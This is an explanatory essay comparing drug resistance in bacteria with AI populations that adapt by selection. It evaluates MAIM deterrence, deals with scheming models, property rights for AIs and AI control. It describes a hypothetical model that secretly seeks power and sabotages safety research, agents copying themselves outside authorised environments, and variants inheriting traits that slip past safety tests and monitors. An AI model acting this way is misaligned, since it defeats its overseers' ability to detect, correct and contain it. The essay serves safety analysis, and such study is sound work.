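# Safety strategies for AI threats that adapt by selection and have no goals to negotiate over

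## What does it mean for a threat to adapt without goals?

Some threats adapt to whatever people do against them without planning or wanting anything. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics this way, and insects become resistant to pesticides. AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems could become hard to control in the same way. Much of the field's work assumes a single AI system that acts on its own aims. Measures designed for such a system may or may not work on a population of AI variants in which the harmful ones leave more copies of themselves. Doctors and farmers have dealt with threats of this sort for decades, so their experience is the obvious place to look for methods.

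Penicillin resistance is a simple example of this process. *Staphylococcus aureus* is a bacterium that many people carry harmlessly in the nose, but it can cause anything from boils to fatal blood infections. When penicillin reached hospitals in the early 1940s, it killed nearly all of these bacteria, but a few produced penicillinase, an enzyme that inactivates the drug. In a patient on penicillin, the ordinary staphylococci died, and the enzyme-producing ones multiplied without that competition and passed the ability on to their descendants. Nurses and patients then carried those descendants from bed to bed. Resistance spread without any bacterium intending to defeat the drug.

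Resistance spread quickly. Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini (2026), in *The Silent Pandemic*, recount how two Boston researchers documented resistant strains in hospital patients in 1942 and how the bacteriologist Mary Barber tracked them at London's Hammersmith Hospital. Barber found very few resistant strains from before 1944. Their share rose from 12.5% to 38% between April 1946 and June 1947, and she reported 59% in 1948. Resistance was common in other hospitals too. Chambers (2001), in *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?*, estimates that a quarter of hospital strains were resistant within about six years of the drug's introduction. In Danish blood samples from 1957 to 1966, 85% to 90% of infections that began in hospital were resistant.

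### How selection works

Biologists call this process selection. Variants that leave more copies become more common, without any foresight or intent. A variant is a version of an organism that differs from others in some trait it can pass on, and a variant together with all its descendants makes up a lineage. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) attributes the most cited statement of what selection needs to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The core of that statement is three conditions. Members of the population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and the variants must leave unequal numbers of offspring. The staphylococci on a penicillin ward met all three conditions, none of which requires a mind.

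Unequal copying is not enough to show selection, because it can happen by luck. If a nurse on a busy ward happens to carry one strain and a nurse on a quiet ward another, the first strain will spread further whatever its traits. Biologists call such accidental change drift. In selection, the trait itself has to cause the difference in copying, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* finds missing from many short summaries of Darwin. Penicillinase meets this requirement because the enzyme enables its carriers to survive the drug.

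Fitness is the number of copies or successors that a variant leaves in a given environment, relative to the others there. It doesn't measure strength or quality in any wider sense. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, a mathematical study of AI systems that copy themselves, Cadotte (2026) writes fitness as w(z, E), where z is the inherited traits and E is the environment. The same traits can go from useless to decisive when E changes, as the enzyme did when penicillin arrived. A selection pressure is anything in the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others. Resistance is a heritable trait that lets a variant survive a drug. *Genomic resistance in historical clinical isolates increased in frequency and mobility* (Kaul, Souque and colleagues, 2025) defines clinical resistance as survival at a dose higher than a patient can safely take. By extension, the word covers traits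 that let an AI variant survive a safeguard, meaning any test, filter, restriction or removal procedure that people use to keep harmful AI behaviour out of use.

A short formula gives the speed. Take two variants, one resistant and one susceptible. Let p be the resistant share of the population, and let r be the number of descendants a resistant cell leaves for each one that a susceptible cell leaves. The share in the next generation is

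p′ = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p at 10% and r at 2, the numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.2 + 0.9, so the new share is 2/11, or about 18%. The pattern is easier to see in odds. Resistant and susceptible cells start at 1 to 9, and each generation doubles the first number, so the odds become 2 to 9, then 4 to 9, 8 to 9 and 16 to 9. By the fourth generation, resistant cells make up 64% of the population.

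Real drugs produce much larger values of r, so the resistant share of an infection can rise sharply even as the infection shrinks. Suppose an infection of a billion bacteria contains a thousand resistant ones, and one dose kills 999 of every 1,000 susceptible cells but none of the resistant ones. About a million susceptible bacteria remain beside the thousand resistant ones. The infection has shrunk to roughly a thousandth of its former size, but the resistant share has risen from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A second dose, given before anything regrows, raises that share to one half while the total falls again, so someone who tracked only the total would think both doses had worked.

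The same arithmetic gives a rough reading of Barber's figures. The odds of resistant to susceptible strains at Hammersmith were 1 to 7 in April 1946, about 3 to 5 in June 1947 and about 10 to 7 in 1948, a tenfold rise in roughly two years. The reading is rough because her samples came from different patients rather than from one culture, and she linked the increase to the spread of a few resistant strains through the hospital. The ratio therefore reflects transmission between people as well as survival inside them.

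### What a goal-directed adversary has that bacteria lack

A goal-directed adversary represents outcomes, including ones that have not happened, prefers some to others, and chooses its actions by the results it expects from them. For example, a burglar who passes a house with an alarm and breaks into the one next door has imagined being arrested, wants to avoid it, and has chosen the house where arrest seems less likely.

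A population of staphylococci has none of these abilities. Bacteria do react to drugs. The penicillinase of *S. aureus*, for example, is inducible, according to *Molecular Epidemiology of Penicillin-Susceptible Staphylococcus aureus Bacteremia in Australia*, which means that the presence of the drug triggers production of the enzyme. But this is a chemical switch, and the cell does not need to represent what would happen without the enzyme. Fitness resembles a preference in that it ranks variants by how many descendants they leave, but nothing in the population consults this ranking or acts to move up it.

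Selection also doesn't choose by expected results, and this is probably the most important difference in practice. It acts only on results that have already happened. If a hospital announces that it will change to a new drug next month, an opponent like the burglar can start preparing today, but the announcement has no effect on the bacteria. Resistance to the new drug becomes an advantage once the drug is in use and killing bacteria.

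Resistance looks like a countermove because an observer sees mostly the survivors. Penicillinase breaks open the ring of atoms on which penicillin's action depends, and it became common in the places where doctors used penicillin most. Someone who samples a ward after years of penicillin use finds mostly bacteria with this enzyme, because the bacteria with irrelevant traits have died. Removing everything that did not fit leaves a match between trait and problem that would normally suggest a designer. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) describes Darwin's theory as the only scientific alternative to the argument from design. Selection can produce elaborate results, such as the rabies virus's ability to manipulate the mammals it infects. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses this example to argue that an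 organism can exploit another without being the more intelligent of the two.

Experiments provide evidence that a useful change can come before the threat it protects against. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew separate small cultures of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and then exposed them all to a virus that kills it. If contact with the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. If resistance came from mutations during growth, before any virus was present, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation in an early generation leaves hundreds of resistant descendants and a late one leaves a handful. The numbers did vary widely; Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, report that the largest group of cultures had no resistant cells while one or a few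 had hundreds. The variance between small cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498, compared with 3.8 to 27 for repeated samples from a single large culture.

Old bacterial samples show a similar pattern with drugs. Kaul and colleagues compared 1,817 bacterial genomes from a British collection, with specimens going back to 1885, against the year each specimen was isolated. Resistance genes existed before the matching antibiotics came into use but were generally rare, and for most classes of drug they became more common afterwards. The first specimen in the collection, a dysentery bacterium from 1915, is resistant to penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928. The collection is skewed towards British and European patients, and carrying a resistance gene does not guarantee that a living bacterium was resistant. Still, the early genes cannot have been a response to drugs that doctors had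 not yet used.

Luria and Delbrück claimed their result only for one bacterium and one virus, and later work supports that caution. Roughly half of bacteria carry CRISPR systems, which can give them heritable immunity to a virus after they encounter it. Bacteria also acquire resistance genes from one another, sometimes across species. So new variants do not always arise independently of the environment. In AI, people or programs can produce new variants deliberately. But selection can act on variants from any source, as long as they differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies.

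A threat that adapts without goals can still be severe, as drug resistance shows. The World Health Organization (WHO) renewed its warnings about resistance in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) puts the number of people whom drug resistance killed in 2021 at over a million, and the number of deaths connected with it at 4.7 million. The first figure counts only deaths that would not have happened if the infection had been treatable. The second includes those and all other deaths in which a resistant infection played a part. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), a modelling study in *The Lancet*, forecasts 1.91 million deaths in 2050 by the narrower count and 8.22 million by the broader one. CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*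 reports a forecast of more than 39 million deaths from 2025 to 2050 by the narrower count.

These estimates come from models and may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. The study found that resistance was behind a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than population models had suggested.

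### Three ways an AI system could become a threat

Applied to AI, the distinction between planning and selection separates cases that can look alike from outside.

One kind of threat is an AI system that pursues a goal against its developers' wishes. For example, a model might behave well in safety tests because it expects its developers to retrain or withdraw it otherwise, while planning to behave differently once in use. Such a model is a fully goal-directed adversary, because it represents outcomes, prefers some of them, and chooses its behaviour accordingly. Researchers use the term AI control for safety measures designed to work even if a model deliberately tries to defeat them.

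In another, a trait spreads because training, users or markets keep selecting the systems that carry it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) directly compares natural selection in biology with selection among existing variants of a model or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own). No system has to want the trait to spread, and the people selecting the systems may not want it to either.

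*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows this kind of adaptation. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, solved arithmetic problems for pay. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, it left the market and a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt took its place. One version of the market fined agents for wrong answers. Another ignored errors and charged for every token, the small unit of text in which providers measure a model's output. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fallen from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from the same original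 agent.

The experimenters never told the agents how the market paid, and gave them no feedback or memory, so no agent could have schemed to bring this about. The second market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones, but the model gets sums right largely by writing out the steps, so accuracy fell along with length. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was too uneven across runs to be statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction, so the rewording of prompts cannot by itself explain the collapse. This was a toy experiment, with one model, one type of problem, and conditions for selection that the experimenters created deliberately. It shows that selection can degrade AI agents without any of them trying, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory.

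A safety test can act as a selection pressure in much the same way. Suppose a developer has 100 variants of a model, ten of which have a harmful habit, and a test catches eight of the ten. The developer discards those eight and builds the next generation from the remaining 92. If the new variants inherit both the habit and whatever hid it from the test, the same test will catch none of them, and the developer will see a perfect pass rate. The harmful share has fallen from 10% to about 2%. This is an improvement, but the lineages that still carry the habit are now resistant to the test, in the same sense that staphylococci are resistant to penicillin. A model that was deliberately deceiving its examiners could produce the same pass rate, but the remedy might well be different.

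The remaining case is software that copies itself with heritable changes. Cadotte's example is a coding agent with permission to copy itself for large jobs. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them, and a small fraction of copies start making copies outside the environment the developer authorised. Nobody needs to select the variants, because a variant that copies itself more becomes more common for that reason alone. Cadotte proves that selection can push such a population past a safety limit while every individual agent keeps behaving exactly as before.

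The two-variant formula shows how a population's behaviour can change even if no agent's does. Suppose a tenth of the agents make unauthorised copies in 5% of their tasks, the rest never do, and agents in the first group each leave twice as many descendants. The population's average rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9% after one generation and 1.5% after two. A population that met a 1% limit when inspected at the start would therefore exceed it within two generations, though no agent's own rate has changed.

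Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so, but that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". For selection to occur, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect which of them copy again.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

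The same three researchers, two evolutionary biologists and an AI specialist, have named the two main scenarios in which AI populations evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody controls reproduction, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever spreads persists. According to the abstract of their original paper, which The Living Library reprints, selfish copying in ecosystem scenarios "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems.

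The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction, though he thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how near the danger is. He draws a similar one between domestication and blind evolution, and argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that evolution does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous. In his view, the danger depends on which pressures act on them and who controls their reproduction. Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of AI judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests may never reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. The HUN-REN centre, where Müller's co-author Szathmáry works, adds that people bred cattle for traits that left the farmer in control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. It also proposes a general rule that any imperfect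 control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape. The rule assumes that some variant can escape and pass the ability on, which has to be checked case by case.

The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues gives Müller's side some support on the narrower point about breeding. Its designers fixed the payment rule and ran every act of copying, so it was clearly a breeder scenario, yet the population still acquired a fault that no rule had rewarded. The designers controlled the copying but not every trait that the copies carried. They could still stop copying a faulty line once they noticed the fault, which nobody can do in an ecosystem scenario.

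## Which AI safety proposals depend on an adversary with goals?

Several of the best-known AI safety proposals try to change what an adversary expects to gain or lose, so they need an adversary that forms expectations and acts on them. This is sometimes the AI system itself and sometimes a government or company. By contrast, people can stop copying a faulty line of AI systems whether or not those systems want anything. A population of AI variants that evolves by selection may contain nobody to threaten or pay, but the people who build and run it still respond to threats and payments.

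### Deterrence

Deterrence discourages an action with a credible threat that it will be punished or will fail. A prominent version in AI policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They worry that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might be able to dominate all the others, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals. They therefore expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close, and they propose turning these threats into a stable arrangement in which no country dares to race ahead.

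The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would destroy it in return. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works by preemption, not retaliation. A state attacks an AI project because it looks dangerous, without waiting to be attacked, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a rival even if nobody learns who was responsible. The possible attacks escalate from covert tampering and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI.

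The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, compared this plan with the general theory of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions that a successful deterrent has to meet:

1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor that line.
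3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The deterrer is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer is believably willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side could gain on balance.
7. The other side is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

MIRI's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The implicit red line is the start of a large attack, which satellites would almost certainly detect, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm. It is debatable whether China believes the threat and thinks the harm would outweigh the gain, but both governments understand what is in dispute.

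MAIM does worse on the red line. AI companies improve their models gradually and across many abilities at once, so a country can approach full automation of AI research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A foreign government would also have to follow progress that the developers struggle to predict. Supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will lead to inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state that cannot yet tell when the line is crossed has little basis for threatening whoever crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to react, and that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. They point out that no rival has taken down the US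 power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a military response.

The threat may also be too weak. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going more slowly. A delay may seem tolerable to a country pursuing world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, since the rival must spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so. This is a fair point about slowing a race, but it claims less than the word "deterrence" suggests.

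The last condition matters most for a threat without goals. MIRI does not require the deterred party to be perfectly rational, only to consider consequences when it decides. States usually do, though unevenly. Leaders who dislike risk may abandon a project that would probably be sabotaged, even if a calculation of the odds favoured continuing. Leaders who fear that a rival is about to win may continue when they would do better to stop. Domestic politics and a leader's temperament can push a government either way, and so can uncertainty, which makes some leaders cautious and others reckless.

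A simple inequality shows what responsiveness involves. Let q be the chance that a forbidden act is caught and punished, L the loss if that happens, and G the gain if it doesn't. An adversary that weighs its options, and cares only about the average result, refrains when

qL > (1 − q)G

With G at 10 and q at 20%, the right-hand side is 8, so the loss has to exceed 40. If better monitoring raises q to 50%, the loss only has to exceed 10. A deterrer can improve detection, increase the penalty, or change what the adversary believes about either. But q, L and G are the adversary's own estimates. A clearer or larger threat may still deter a reckless government that estimates them poorly. Bacteria and goalless software don't estimate them at all, so a threat has no effect on them until somebody carries it out, and punishment can then work only by changing which variants remain.

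MAIM does not depend on the dangerous AI having goals, because it threatens governments rather than the AI. If a national project were about to produce a population of AI variants that spreads by selection alone, the host government could still lose its data centres, and its leaders could still decide that the project wasn't worth the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja list loss of control among the reasons why even a country's allies would object to a recursion, and that reason applies whether or not the AI that escapes control has goals.

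Selection does strain other parts of the scheme. A red line at fully automated AI research catches a deliberate national project, but a harmful trait can also spread through ordinary commercial use without any government deciding to allow it, as the wrong answers did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. The unwanted result then occurs without anyone crossing the line, so the first condition fails. Threatening a government also achieves little in an ecosystem scenario, because the copies are already multiplying outside anyone's authority and no government can order them to stop. MIRI would prefer much earlier red lines, when advanced chips are manufactured or gathered into large data centres. These would also suit the selection case better, at least for variants that need a lot of hardware, because they don't depend on recognising a particular kind of research.

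MAIM has supporters and critics in 2026, but the work published this year mostly treats sabotage as something governments might drift into or should plan for, rather than as declared policy. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The simplest game is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides would do best overall by cooperating but each does better for itself by defecting. Both countries end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse in Root's models. Cooperation becomes plausible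 once the model includes growing risks such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues, more hopefully, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on how large the shared losses are. In a made-up example, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each country then does better by defecting, whatever its rival does. But if any defection also creates a shared risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by 3, a lone defector gets only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a country that trusts its rival has no reason to defect. If it expects its rival to defect, defecting is still better than holding back, by −2 to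 −3. Mutual restraint is therefore stable but not guaranteed, and each country still needs to know what the other is doing.

American and Chinese officials have so far talked about AI more than they have agreed on it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In a June working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries and called both the commercial race and the superpower race barely controlled. CNAS also urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which suggests that there is no settled doctrine on intervention, or at least no public one. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official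 Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the CNAS report also considers how a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the one in the lead by infiltration or cyberattack.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three steps and assigns a probability to each. China would have to expect near-total loss of power if the United States reached superintelligence alone (70%). It would then have to attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months (60%). The United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and multiplying them simplifies by treating the steps as independent. Delaney's own remarks imply that they are not, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.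 All three steps concern what governments believe and want, rather than what the AI wants.

### Deals with misaligned AIs

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI systems working against their developers, has proposed bargaining with the AI directly. Its *Making deals with early schemers* begins with a story set in 2028, in which a company's best model secretly wants power but knows it is too weak to seize it. The model does its work most of the time because it expects the company to be watching. It occasionally and quietly sabotages safety research, but never attempts a takeover. The company learns nothing from it before deploying a much more capable successor that is also misaligned. That deployment eventually leads to an AI takeover, which a deal with the first model might have prevented.

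The argument for a deal starts from what a misaligned model wants and how poor its other options are. It wants influence over the future, but it has perhaps a 1% chance or less of gaining much by itself, and a newer model will soon replace it. Helping a successor take over would benefit it only if the successor shared its goals or had a reason to repay it. Shared goals are unlikely if training gives misaligned models goals more or less at random, and the model cannot agree on repayment with a successor that does not exist yet. It could secretly try to shape the successor's goals, but its own developers failed to control its goals even though they worked openly and had far better feedback.

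The company would then offer to donate money to a foundation and earmark it for that AI's interests. The AI could spend it on anything that isn't harmful, such as a cause it cares about or computing time to reflect on its own values. A third party would probably hold most of the money in escrow until society was stable enough to judge whether the AI had kept its word. In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned, stop its sabotage, point out security flaws and work honestly on making later systems safe. The company would then train it on documents about the agreement so that it remembered the terms in other settings.

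An AI might doubt these promises, because today's AI systems are not legal persons and cannot take a company to court. The foundation is meant to help, since the AI would have to trust trustees chosen for their commitment to the task instead of a company with money at stake. Redwood Research adds that people can first build a record of keeping smaller promises, and can take costly public steps, such as endowing the foundation in advance, that they would be unlikely to take if they meant to cheat.

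Whether the AI should accept the bargain depends on a comparison like the one for deterrence. Suppose the AI values control of the whole future at 100 and has a 1% chance of getting it, so refusing the deal is worth 1. If the company offers something worth 3 and the AI thinks there is a 50% chance of being paid, the offer is worth 1.5 and the AI should accept. If the AI thinks the chance is only 20%, the same offer is worth 0.6, and the company would have to promise something worth more than 5. Redwood Research warns that the company cannot keep raising the offer to make up for distrust, because a wildly generous promise is hard to believe. The company may still have plenty of room to bargain, because the AI's help against a more dangerous successor could be worth far more to people than a 1% chance of power is worth to the AI.

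Redwood Research regards credibility as the main obstacle to deals with AIs, and borrows from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states go to war. Each side knows things that it has a reason to hide. An AI that enters negotiations may reveal its misalignment and get nothing in return, and by default it won't remember the conversation. Either side may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Developers already teach models invented facts in experiments, so a model has good reason to suspect that the deal is invented too, and the AI can hardly prove that it won't attempt a takeover later. Redwood Research thinks that Fearon's third cause, a prize that neither side will divide, is rare in practice. Judging the AI's performance is also hard, and may have to wait for better tools.

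Another obstacle, which applies directly to threats without goals, is that the model may be unable to make a deal at all. Redwood Research expects that models trained on news about such deals will sometimes ask for one even though they were never scheming, or because one of several inconsistent patterns in their behaviour produced the request. It therefore proposes paying only AIs that are scheming and can help. The AIs it has in mind act strategically, can learn the terms and stick to them, have some basic trust in people, and want things that people can provide without giving up much. These are all properties of a goal-directed and fairly consistent adversary.

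A variant that spreads by selection has no goals that a reward for confessing or staying silent could serve. It may have a harmful habit that it can't report, because it never hid the habit on purpose. It may still generate text accepting an offered reward, but this proves little, because producing text is what language models do. If developers kept and copied the models that gave the most convincing confessions, such confessions would become more common, whether or not they were true.

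Even if one member of a population has goals, a deal with it is weak because its promise does not bind the other lineages. If keeping the promise means copying itself less or using fewer resources, variants that made no promise will outgrow it, and after enough generations the lineage that kept the promise will be a small minority.

### Legal rights as a reason to trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making bargaining with AI systems a normal part of the law. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises their argument that rights to make contracts and hold property would let people and AIs trade repeatedly, to the benefit of both. These rights would give an AI an income to protect. Without them, it cannot keep what it earns or enforce a promise, so it has little to lose by taking what it wants. If trade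 brought an AI 2 units a year and an attack offered a 50% chance of gaining 10, the attack would be worth 5 units on average, less than three years of trade.

Unlike Redwood Research's proposal, this one needs no special fund and does not require the AI to reveal that it is misaligned. The AI can be paid in small amounts for work that people can check, so neither side has to trust the other much at any one time. The incentive still depends on an AI that looks ahead, because one that gave no weight to next year's income would gain nothing from the right to earn it.

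Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people and fear nothing from them. Mohseni's paper is largely about that case. Its model divides one unit of resources between humans and AI. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, by a factor s, so people need only a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI existed. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to keep their labour and institutions going. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of the full amount, so θ measures how independent of people it is. For an AI that cares nothing for human welfare, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

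θ < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and the share that sustains human labour)

Working alone, the AI keeps everything but produces only θ. If it gives people a share x that is large enough to sustain them, it keeps 1 − x at full productivity, so it gains only when 1 − x is greater than θ. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive, so that people need a quarter of them to live as well as before, and a tenth would be enough to sustain their labour. If θ is 0.6, people can have 30%, which leaves them better off than before AI, and the AI produces 0.7 instead of 0.6. If θ rises to 0.9, the AI will not give up more than a tenth, which at four times the productivity leaves people with the equivalent of 40% of what they once had.

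The AI's raw capability does not appear in the condition because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The exchange ends when the AI becomes sufficiently independent of people, and Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that independence grows with capability. Independence need not grow if new tasks for people keep appearing. Once the AI is fully independent, people's only leverage is the ability to do damage, so trade has turned back into deterrence. In the example, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of everything the AI could otherwise produce. Even when some division would benefit both sides, bargaining does not guarantee it. Each side is sure only of what it would have if talks failed, and for people that may be less than they had before AI.

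Mohseni assumes only that AI systems behave as if they pursued goals, and makes no claim about what goes on inside them. Even so, contracts would not work on a population without goals in which the greediest variants spread fastest, though from outside it looks like something that wants resources. A contract requires a party to accept less now in return for more later, but variants that accept less now leave fewer copies now, and the prospect of later income does not make up for this. Mohseni's result for such a population is that alignment lasts only while somebody reliably imposes losses on misaligned variants. Developers impose such a loss when they retire a model, as do customers when they stop using it, and the model need not foresee either. Where AI is merely a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party to the bargain, so giving the AI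 a right to own property would give that right to the wrong party.

### AI control

AI control treats deliberate subversion by the model as the worst case to prepare for. Unlike Redwood Research's deals, it doesn't try to persuade or compensate the model, although the two approaches can be used together. Developers who use AI control need not believe that their model is scheming, just as an engineer can design a bridge to hold twice the heaviest expected load without predicting that such a load will come.

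This suggests a hopeful argument that measures that hold against a clever opponent should also hold against one without goals. The argument is sound within its scope. Suppose a measure keeps harm below some limit whatever a model with given abilities does. The same limit then applies to a variant with the same abilities but no goals, whether it found the most damaging behaviour by planning or by accident.

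Even so, some of the protection disappears when the opponent has no goals. In Redwood Research's story, the model mostly behaves because it expects the company's measures to catch it, so the measures discourage harmful attempts as well as block them. A variant without expectations cannot be discouraged. It will make every attempt that its inherited habits produce, and the measures can protect only by blocking those attempts. On the other hand, developers have little need to keep safeguards secret from a variant that cannot plan, though secrecy matters a great deal against a model that could plan around them.

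The argument has a more serious problem: it assumes that a system's abilities and behavior stay fixed, but selection changes them. A limit on harm applies to a model with certain abilities, or to close copies of it. In an evolving population, successors inherit changes, and after some generations the systems in use may no longer be the ones anyone assessed. If they have become more capable or developed new behaviors, the old limit does not apply to them.

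Inheritance also changes what a small failure rate means. If a safeguard misses one harmful variant in 100 at random, a variant that gets through once faces the same odds the next time, and only one in 10,000 will get through twice. But if an inherited trait causes the misses, the survivors and their descendants will get through every time, as in the earlier example of the safety test with a perfect pass rate. A strict worst-case assessment would have counted that trait as a failure from the start. However, developers can't count traits that they haven't found or that don't exist yet, so they have to look again whenever the population changes.

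Control measures designed to catch a saboteur may also miss faults produced by selection, because they look for behaviour that would serve a saboteur's purposes and these faults often serve no purpose. The agents in the simulated market became bad at arithmetic because short answers cost less. A scheming model would have had little use for this, so a search for deliberate subversion could easily have missed it. Whether control measures would have limited the damage depends on whether anyone had already counted wrong sums as a harm.

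The number of agents also matters. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of harmful actions, and 100 agents each attempt one a month. The chance that at least one gets through in a given month is about 10%, which might be acceptable for a minor harm. If the population doubles every month, there will be 102,400 agents after ten months, and about 100 harmful actions will get through each month even though the safeguard still stops 99.9% of them. Examining the agents one at a time wouldn't help either, since Cadotte's proof shows that a population can exceed a safety limit while each agent behaves just as before. A worst-case analysis can allow for this if it limits the total harm and assumes a maximum number of copies, but something else then has to keep the population below that maximum.

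Control keeps much of its value against a threat without goals if developers repeat the assessment as the systems change and separately limit how many systems there are. Both requirements come from thinking about populations, as doctors and farmers have had to do with drug and pesticide resistance, rather than from imagining a cleverer opponent.

### Sorting the proposals

Some measures don't assume that the threat has goals, such as removing a harmful variant, limiting the number of copies, or cutting off the hardware they run on. The threat can still evolve resistance to these measures, as pathogens have to many drugs, but the measures don't require it to understand them. A single proposal can also combine parts that depend on goals with parts that don't. MAIM's threats are aimed at governments, for instance, but the sabotage itself would stop goalless software on the damaged machines as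 surely as it would stop a scheming model. The table sorts each proposal by the part it mainly relies on, and adds developers' legal liability as another measure aimed at people.

| Group | Proposals | What the other side must do | If the AI has no goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only through the AI's expectations | Threats against an AI; deals with early schemers; contract and property rights for AIs | The AI must compare future outcomes and believe what people tell it | The threat, offer or right has no effect by itself |
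| Assumes goals as a worst case but still helps without them | AI control | Nothing, though an AI that expects to be caught makes fewer attempts | Blocking still works, but developers must reassess changed variants and limit their number |
| Addresses people or states | MAIM; legal liability of developers | Governments or companies must respond to costs and be able to stop the AI | It still works before release, and poorly once copies spread outside anyone's control |
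| Needs no assumption about goals | Removing harmful variants; limiting copies; cutting off hardware | Nothing | It works in the same way, until resistant variants spread |

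## Can punishment or reward work on something that has no intentions?

Threats and offers have no direct effect on an AI without goals, while removing it does. Even so, an evolving population may differ less sharply from a goal-directed adversary than this suggests. The best reason to think so comes from evolutionary game theory, the study of contests in which the players inherit their behaviour. In its models, populations that cannot reason reach outcomes that strategic reasoning would recommend.

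### Strategy without a strategist

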